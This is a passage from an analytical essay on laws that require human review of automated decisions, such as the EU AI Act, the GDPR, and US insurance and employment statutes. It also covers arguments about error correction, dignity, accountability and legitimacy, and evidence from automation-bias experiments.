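| 26(10) | Police deployers | Obtain authorisation for targeted biometric searches of recorded material, with an exception for first identifying a suspect, and never take an adverse legal decision based solely on the system's output |

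Most of these clauses require that people be able to oversee a system, or that someone be assigned to oversee it. They do not require a person to make the decisions. Suppose the invented agency switched to a high-risk AI system that issued all 100,000 decisions automatically. The agency could assign one trained supervisor with the power to reverse results and stop the system. Oversight would have to be proportionate to the risks, so one supervisor might not be enough, but neither article requires the supervisor to approve each refusal. The agency would also need a valid ground under Article 22 of the GDPR for automating the decisions.

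Articles 14(5) and 26(10) come closer to imposing a duty to decide, because someone must do more than watch the system before consequences follow. Article 14(4)(b) requires only that the provider help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, and a person can be aware of it and still defer to the system every time.

Overseers also depend on information from companies further up the supply chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a hypothetical hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider of the hiring system must show that it complies with the Act, but the model's developer may not give it the technical information it needs. The deployer then struggles to maintain meaningful oversight. For example, a recruiter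 may be allowed to move an applicant up the list but have nobody to ask why the model ranked that applicant at the bottom.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways authorities could check these duties, from simple checklists to expensive empirical tests of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the invented agency's system has a stop button and that the supervisor attended a course, but it would take an empirical test to find out whether the supervisor would stop a bad batch of refusals.

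None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. EU legislators delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

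Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the invented agency introduced its new AI system in November 2027 and didn't significantly change the design, it could wait until August 2030 to meet Articles 14 and 26, leaving claimants to rely on the GDPR and national law alone for almost three years.

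### Laws that require more from the person

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, regulates employers' use of automated decision systems. It distinguishes between relying *solely* on a system and relying *primarily* on it, and requires corroboration from other information. A manager who reads one other document, such as the personnel file, no longer relies solely on a score, but still relies primarily on it if the score determines the decision.

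According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), the bill's March version would have required an employer to order an independent investigation by a human reviewer if the employer used a system's output to help decide on discipline, dismissal or deactivation. To corroborate the output, the reviewer could have used managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's work product, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the employer could not corroborate the output, or the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not have used it against the worker.

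The committee illustrated the need for meaningful human review with the case of Mr Diallo, whom the BBC interviewed in 2018. His former manager had been laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the system treated him as dismissed. His passes and accounts stopped working, and guards escorted him out. His current manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. Anyone who had compared the system's record with his three-year contract would have found the mistake.

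Requiring corroboration gives a reviewer something to consider besides the score, which most laws don't do. But it also suggests that the reviewer should find support for the score. Almost any personnel file contains a late arrival or a lukewarm evaluation, and a reviewer looking for support can stop there. A fair investigation would also have to look for evidence that the system was wrong.

Several American states have gone further for medical cover and reserve certain refusals for a clinician. Their wording differs in ways that matter:

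- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances.
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
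- Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas's SB 815 prohibits the use of an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection.

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can simply add another reason to the software's recommendation. The Texas rule looks the strictest, but it is unclear whether software that only sorts a request into a "likely refusal" pile has partly made the decision. California's rule specifies what the clinician must consider, so a patient can point to something the clinician ignored. All four rules concern refusals and leave insurers largely free to let software approve care.

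### Reviewers at Cigna and Uber

A medical licence guarantees that a reviewer has some competence, but not that they spend enough time on each case. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis with the treatment and flagged mismatches. Doctors could then sign off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

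Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also pointed out that the patients had already received the treatment. A denial therefore didn't stop them from getting care, but it could still leave them with the bill.

Doing 300,000 reviews at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. It would take 120,000 hours at the 24 minutes per file available at the invented agency. A doctor who has not opened the file cannot have weighed the patient's history, though spotting a mistyped code doesn't take 24 minutes and a batch of identical cases may need only one careful look. These doctors had the competence and presumably the authority to disagree, but they lacked the time and information to find out whether they should. Their work would have met a law that required only a doctor's signature, but it should not meet California's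 current rule.

Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the reviewers' part was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not given the drivers a hearing or made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

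In the parallel case against Ola, the court also found no adequate human involvement in the company's fraud scores, earnings profiles and deductions from drivers' pay, so it ordered Ola to explain how these worked.

Unlike the later Uber fine, these rulings address review that is human in name only. They also help with the problem of evidence, because the court counted missing evidence against Uber, the only party that could have supplied it. If other courts do the same, a deployer that wants credit for human review will have to record what its reviewers do.

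### The English duty to make inquiries

English law addresses the same problem by examining the quality of the decision, whether or not software took part. The leading case, *Tameside* (1976), did not involve computers. A newly elected council in Greater Manchester wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish them. He could do so only if the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had no adequate basis for concluding that it was, and that his order was unlawful.

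Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Public decision-makers in England now have a general duty to take such steps. If the invented agency were English, a caseworker who saw an unexplained jump in a claimant's income might have to ask about it before confirming a refusal. If a reasonable official would have seen that the figure needed explaining, the agency could not defend the refusal on the ground that the software had already checked it.

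*Tameside* fits automated decisions well because it concerns the inquiry that someone actually made, which a job title and a sign-off box don't prove. But it is a weak standard in other respects. It applies to public bodies, not to Uber or a private insurer. The decision-maker also has wide freedom to choose how far to inquire, and judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient, so a hurried caseworker can do poor work without breaching the standard.

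### Review after the event

A person who has received a solely automated decision may be able to ask for a human to reconsider it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote its guidance mainly for review before a decision, but it considers the components of that guidance relevant to these later reviews too. An advantage of later review is that the claimant can explain what went wrong and send documents that the software never had. But the claimant's rent may already be overdue, and the review helps only people who ask for it. If 1,000 of the invented agency's 5,000 wrongly treated claimants ask, the other 4,000 decisions remain unchanged even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

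People need to understand a decision to know whether to ask for human review. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

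The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had applied to her data. The company did not have to hand over the algorithm, and doing so would not have been enough, because most people would learn very little from a complex formula. It could instead tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers. Austria could not make trade secrets override the right to an explanation as a general rule.

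The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave more practical advice on this in draft guidelines published in April 2026. Under the guidelines, as described in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should offer a general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision, covering the kinds of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they should also give a personal explanation with the data they used about that individual, how much each factor counted and any intermediate scores. Explanations should avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly". An organisation with a genuine trade secret may limit what it discloses, but must say that it has done so and why.

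For the claimant with the back payment, the general explanation would be that income affects entitlement, which she presumably knew. The personal one would be that the agency had counted her income as €1,900 a month and would have paid her if the figure had been below €1,400. She would see at once that €1,900 was not her monthly wage, and could send the reviewer the payslip missing from the file.

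## Reasons for requiring a human decision-maker, and the objections

Laws that require human review often leave the reviewer's purpose unclear. Supporters argue that people correct errors, that respect for someone requires that a person judge them, that somebody must answer for the decision, and that people accept human decisions as legitimate. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the motives behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. That conclusion seems too broad, because the arguments have different weaknesses and justify different kinds of review.

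### Correcting errors

1. Software makes some wrong decisions about people.
2. If people review its decisions, they will correct more errors than they introduce.
3. The law should require checks that reduce the number of wrong decisions.
4. Therefore, the law should require human review.

People can easily improve on very bad software. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit later found 93% of these accusations were wrong. The error rate was 44% when a person had reviewed the accusation, which is much lower but still very high.

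As software improves, reviewers have fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones they could overturn by mistake. Suppose reviewers at the invented benefits agency overturn 60% of its 5,000 wrong decisions, which corrects 3,000. If they also overturn 4% of the 95,000 right ones, they introduce 3,800 new errors, and the total rises from 5,000 to 5,800. Because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, review reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn is more than 19 times the share of right ones they overturn.

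In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) makes this danger part of a broader case against such a right. Huq focuses on predictions that public bodies make in large numbers, such as those used in welfare and bail, and accepts that machines are unsuited to moral judgements. Huq cites several studies in which officials who overrode a risk tool made its predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq also points out that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply after the US Supreme Court freed the judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005. This is weaker evidence because it shows inconsistency, and without an agreed correct sentence it can't show whether judges made more errors.

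Supporters of review can point to people like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that people with bad claims will appeal too, that reviewers can't easily distinguish those claims from valid ones like Taylor's, and that wealth and education may determine who appeals. Wrongly approved claims also use money that could have gone to eligible people.

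This answer treats all errors as equal. Suppose reviewers who hear appeals reverse 300 wrong refusals and 400 right ones. Errors rise by 100, but a wrongful refusal can leave someone homeless, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money that it may recover. Huq also argues that when the law fixes which facts matter, a claimant's new information will rarely make a difference. But an agency can apply a fixed income limit to the wrong income, for example when its software counts a back payment as a monthly wage. The error argument is therefore stronger for reviews in which claimants can supply information the software lacked than for having a person review every file.

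### Respect for the person

1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone must treat them as a person, not an object.
2. It fails to do so if software alone judges them, even if the result is correct.
3. Therefore, a person must judge every case that leads to a serious decision.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. In the strong version, a human's involvement shows respect in itself. In the weak version, it matters because of what the reviewer does for the person concerned, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting them contest the result.

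Huq doubts that human judgement is more respectful than automated judgement. In a busy welfare office, claimants may have to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a hurry and may dislike them. An impersonal program could spare them that. Huq mentions that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that software might also reduce the stigma of claiming benefits. On this view, the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference that the next generation may not share.

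Defenders of the dignity argument can accept all of this about bad welfare offices. A contemptuous official shows that human judgement doesn't guarantee respect, but respect may still require it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) deny that machines should replace people just because people are flawed, and argue that decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations. Feeling comfortable is also different from being respected. A claimant may prefer to enter her debts on a screen but still want a person to listen if the agency refuses her claim.

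The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, has a more specific answer. An institution could compute a person's identity from their data in several ways, each producing a different picture, so respect means letting the person reject the calculation or demand another. If the agency's software classes a freelancer as well-off after one good month, for example, she could ask the agency to average her income over the year.

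Huq replies that designers have already built reasons into the software, and that human officials generalise about people too. Both points are true, but the designers' reasons for refusing claims that still lack a document after ten days don't explain to a claimant why the deadline should apply while she was in hospital.

The deeper disagreement is about what a state owes its citizens, which evidence about error rates can't settle. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim to people's allegiance depends on their taking part as responsible equals. Huq admits to having no complete response to this argument but doesn't find it compelling. The weak version of the dignity argument is easier to defend, but it gives less support for requiring a human reviewer, because software that took claimants' input and re-evaluated its results might do part of the reviewer's job.

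### Someone to answer for the decision

1. When a decision wrongs someone, somebody must answer for it by explaining it, correcting it and accepting any blame.
2. Software cannot accept blame.
3. Only a person who took part in the decision can answer for it.
4. Therefore, a person must take part in every decision that could wrong someone.

A person can take part in a decision without having much control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, blaming a person who had limited control over it similarly protects the technology's reputation.

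One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters and that designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

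The same thing happened after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was off.

Operators don't always get the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already spent months studying the causes when the story became public. A benefits reviewer is easier to blame than those technicians were, because the agency can always say that the reviewer could have changed the decision.

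A nominal reviewer is useful to an organisation even before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adapts the term "greenwashing" to describe talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look safe without disclosing what the person does. Wilson and colleagues partly blame the metaphor. In a robot's control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. A system that decides on loans or benefits has no such loop, so the phrase leaves it unclear when the person steps in or what they can change. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions, and whether there is any evidence of it. Kaczmarczyk (2026), writing about human oversight under EU law in *Iluzja kontroli* ("The illusion of control"), similarly argues that a person who passively authorises a system's decisions can make them look legitimate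 and hide the lack of control.

These criticisms defeat the claim that only a participant can answer for a decision. A reviewer who couldn't have changed the result can't properly answer for it, but people who never saw the file sometimes can, such as the official who set the ten-day deadline, the manager who allowed reviewers ten seconds per case, or the company that sold the software. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability to such people. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures that were often beyond their control.

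Requiring a human decision-maker can still provide accountability if the people held responsible are those with control over the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise, responsibility belongs higher up. The risk then is that so many people shaped the system that each can blame another, so the law would have to name someone, such as the head of the agency.

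### Acceptance as legitimate

1. Institutions should make decisions in ways that the people affected can accept as legitimate.
2. People are more likely to accept a decision as legitimate if a person took part in it.
3. Therefore, a person should take part.

There is good evidence that people react this way. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which participants considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a growing number of studies show people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved.

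A human reviewer can increase people's trust in an automated decision without contributing anything to it. In-Mind points out that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor could neither explain it nor change it. Humanwashing works because of this trust. Research described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) found that people were more willing to use automated recommendations when a human was in the loop, but that the human monitors were less likely to adjust large errors than small ones.

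Following public preferences can also lead to worse decisions. Huq reports that in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. It went back to human judgement, which was much worse at finding them. Public preferences may also change. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, suggests that people may one day call for AI to make government decisions.

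The argument is better if it is about whether people *should* accept a decision. In-Mind describes what people expect from a human decision-maker, including an explanation, attention to their circumstances and a chance to change the decision-maker's mind. A claimant has good reason to accept the process if she gets these things, but not if she gets only a person's signature on a refusal letter.

### Nine roles for one reviewer

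Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they put a human in the loop. At the invented agency, they would look like this:

| Role | What the reviewer is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, results that don't suit the circumstances, and bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons for a decision |
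| Dignitary | Make sure that a person considers the claimant's case |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Enter claimants' information and translate the results for them |

One person can have several of these roles, but some are hard to combine. A reviewer has to doubt a refusal to correct errors in it, but has to defend it when justifying it to the claimant. Correcting a result requires the power to change it, while justifying it honestly requires only an understanding of how the software reached it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither, and a reviewer who expects to be blamed for overruling the software has good reason to approve its errors.

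Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals gives several of these roles to one referee. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a tool that uses the hearing transcript and evidence to recommend a ruling, along with its own analysis. The referee signs and issues the decision if they agree with it. Otherwise they revise it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. The plan aims to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, during which the referee is supposed to catch the tool's errors, adopt its reasons and take responsibility for the outcome. The investigations might improve the tool, but they also make disagreeing more trouble than agreeing.

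When one person both approves decisions and oversees the process, Baum and Laux call for safeguards in the system's structure and in what that person knows. At the agency, the simplest safeguard would be to have a second person oversee the process, since caseworkers are badly placed to notice that their own approvals have become routine.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play, partly because the official reason may not be the real one. Professionals who want to protect their jobs can say they are needed to catch errors. If errors were the real concern, the law could require better software instead.

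### When the system is more accurate than its reviewers

In-Mind describes a hypothetical medical tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while doctors manage 80%. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and two possible diagnoses, and that DocBot's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. The doctors will disagree with DocBot on 260 patients, and DocBot will be right on 180 of them. If the doctors overrule it every time they disagree, they will correct 80 errors and introduce 180.

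Doctors who are less accurate than an AI overall could still help if they knew when to trust their own judgment, for instance because they had noticed that a blood sample came from the wrong patient. But a review of over a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that adding people generally made decisions worse when the AI was better than they were.

Suppose tests show that the benefits software does better alone than with its reviewers, even after giving extra weight to wrongful refusals. The error argument then gives the agency a reason not to have a person review every decision. Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require software that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual performance standards. People would still need to audit the software, but not to decide individual cases.

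The dignity argument still applies when compulsory review causes more errors, but the agency also owes respect to the people harmed by those errors. If review raises the number of wrong decisions from 5,000 to 5,800, the agency wrongs 800 more people. Accepting those extra errors for the sake of dignity is hard to defend for routine claims. It is more plausible in criminal sentencing, where Crootof and colleagues think a judge might be worth keeping even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

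In benefits cases, dignity is a reason to give anyone who asks a hearing before a person who can reopen the case. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. A claimant whom the software has refused outright has little to lose from a reviewer's mistakes, so the cost falls mainly on public funds.

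Accountability requires an official who can change or suspend the system and who must explain its errors, including to the people it harmed. This doesn't require anyone to approve individual files. The official would instead review the system's rules and overall results, and would need enough technical help to understand them.

The legitimacy argument justifies the most limited kind of review. The reviewer must be able to tell claimants truthfully why the software refused them and how to challenge the refusal, but doesn't need the power to reverse it. A reviewer without that power should say so at the start. Otherwise, a claimant may waste her appeal period arguing with someone like the motor-vehicle clerk in Crootof and colleagues' example, who can only answer, "that's all the computer will let me do".

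## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Three proportions determine whether human review reduces the number of wrong decisions. The *error share*, e, is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. The *hit rate*, h, is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers overturn. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn.

### The break-even point

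When there are only two possible results, such as paying or refusing, overturning a wrong decision makes it right and overturning a right one makes it wrong. The share of wrong decisions after review is therefore

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the ones they introduce. Review helps only if the total is lower than e, which is true when

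h/f > (1 − e)/e

For the benefits agency, where e is 5%, this is the ratio of 19 given earlier. If reviewers overturn 60% of wrong decisions and 10% rather than 4% of right ones, they still correct 3,000 errors but introduce 9,500 new ones, leaving the agency with 11,500 errors. About three-quarters of their 12,500 changes are mistakes, though someone who saw only the total number of changes might think the reviewers were thorough.

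The threshold rises steeply as the software improves:

| Share of the software's decisions that are wrong | h must be more than this many times f | Highest f at which reviewers with h = 60% still help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 26% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

The more accurate a system is, the more easily its reviewers can make its decisions worse. In Michigan, 93% of automated fraud accusations were wrong, so reviewers had few correct ones to overturn. When a system is wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers can easily overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones.

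The formula gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. Suppose wrongful refusals are worse, and the agency's software refuses 20,000 claims and grants 80,000, with 5% of each wrong. If the same reviewers check only the refusals, they correct 600 wrongful refusals and introduce 1,900 wrongful grants. The total number of errors rises, but the review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful grant. If they check only the grants, they stop 2,400 wrongful grants but wrongly refuse 7,600 people.

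If a wrongful refusal is w times as bad as a wrongful grant, the break-even ratio is (1 − e)/(we) for reviewing refusals and w(1 − e)/e for reviewing grants. With w at 5, the ratios are 3.8 and 95. Giving more weight to wrongful refusals therefore strengthens the case for reviewing refusals but weakens the case for reviewing every decision. The American laws that let software approve medical cover but require a clinician to refuse it fit this arithmetic well.

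### Green's survey of 41 policies

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers catch enough of a system's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

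Green's first finding is that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong recommendations, and when they override the software, they usually make the result worse. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk tools, frequently to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

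Human review is difficult partly because a government adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that spotting these mistakes is harder than making the prediction.

The second finding is that these policies legitimise faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it must not change any, there is no reason to use it.

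Green also gives an example of the blame-shifting that Elish described. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green is especially critical of official guidance that treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign of rubber-stamping. An agency can raise its override rate by telling reviewers to disagree more often, but the break-even formula implies that most of the extra overrides will be mistakes unless reviewers get better at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones.

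The evidence for the first finding is uneven. When a judge detains someone against a tool's recommendation, the judge may be weighing a factor the tool doesn't include, and there is no agreed right answer to check the decision against. The racial disparities are harder to excuse. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the tool's errors. "Cannot" is therefore too strong as a general rule, but a government can't rely on this exception if it has never checked whether its own staff resemble those in Allegheny County or the police in London.

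Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the government. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval.

### Radiologists and planted errors

Experiments can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

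When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These figures can stand in for h and f. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, h has to be more than 2.3 times f for the radiologists to improve on the suggestions:

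| Who rates the 40 images | h | f | h/f | Expected wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supposed AI alone | – | – | – | 12 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 11.5 |

Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. At the benefits agency's error rate of 5%, they would have fallen far short of the ratio of 19.

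But the radiologists probably did better than the table suggests. BI-RADS has several categories, and a reader who chose the one next to the correct category counts as wrong. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI, so some of the errors may be due to difficult images. Difficulty can't explain the whole drop of more than 35 points in every group, unless the 12 images with wrong suggestions happened to be much harder than the other 28.

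*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the medical imaging news site AuntMinnie, describes a later experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at those images. They seem to have looked less carefully from the start, rather than examining the evidence and then deferring to the AI.

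False alarms from software can mislead people too, though experience seems to help. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the mammography results suggest that they aren't.

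### Knee scans and independent evidence

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites another medical experiment as an example of the AI Act's oversight duty failing. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each read every scan twice, with and without AI suggestions, at least 14 days apart. With AI, they made 290 wrong diagnoses in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was also wrong, and the clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly without it. The researchers classed these errors as automation bias.

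That percentage is a share of the errors that remained, and there weren't many. The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with AI. Judging from the study's counts, the AI was right in about 91% of readings, so the clinicians also improved on the AI. They reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of the readings where the AI was wrong, and went wrong in about 0.7% of those where it was right. The ratio h/f was therefore more than 90, compared with a break-even ratio of about 10.

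Automation bias made the clinicians less accurate on those difficult readings. They got about 77% right without the AI's suggestion and about 67% with it. Some of the 132 cases may just be inconsistency, since clinicians also changed their minds in the other direction. None of the clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

The results also suggest that people who are less accurate than a system don't always make it worse. Fifteen of the clinicians were orthopaedic doctors without specialist training in sports medicine. They were right 79% of the time on their own, well below the AI's accuracy, and 95.5% of the time with its help. They evidently accepted most of its suggestions and rejected some of the bad ones.

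The clinicians may have managed this because they also saw the patient's medical history, while the software analysed only the scan. The researchers did not vary who had access to the history, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, described on Oxford Law Blogs, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's maths test scores from short personal profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers told them that both were equally accurate. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points.

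The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the decline was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. The students adjusted the worst estimates less often and by smaller amounts. A student with a short profile had little chance of knowing which estimates were far off. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County were in a better position to know, because they had the report about the child as well as the score.

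A benefits reviewer who sees only the software's income figure is in the same position as the students, while one who also has the payslip is more like the staff in Allegheny County.

### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether overseers would stop a system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who performed well.

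About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had an AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality had contributed to their grade.

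The warning did not change how closely people followed the system, and the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI had no clear gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led its users to choose fewer Italians.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The system still influenced enough choices to reverse the direction of the gender bias, but a regulator who saw professionals reject nearly half of its recommendations would probably conclude that they were exercising independent judgement.

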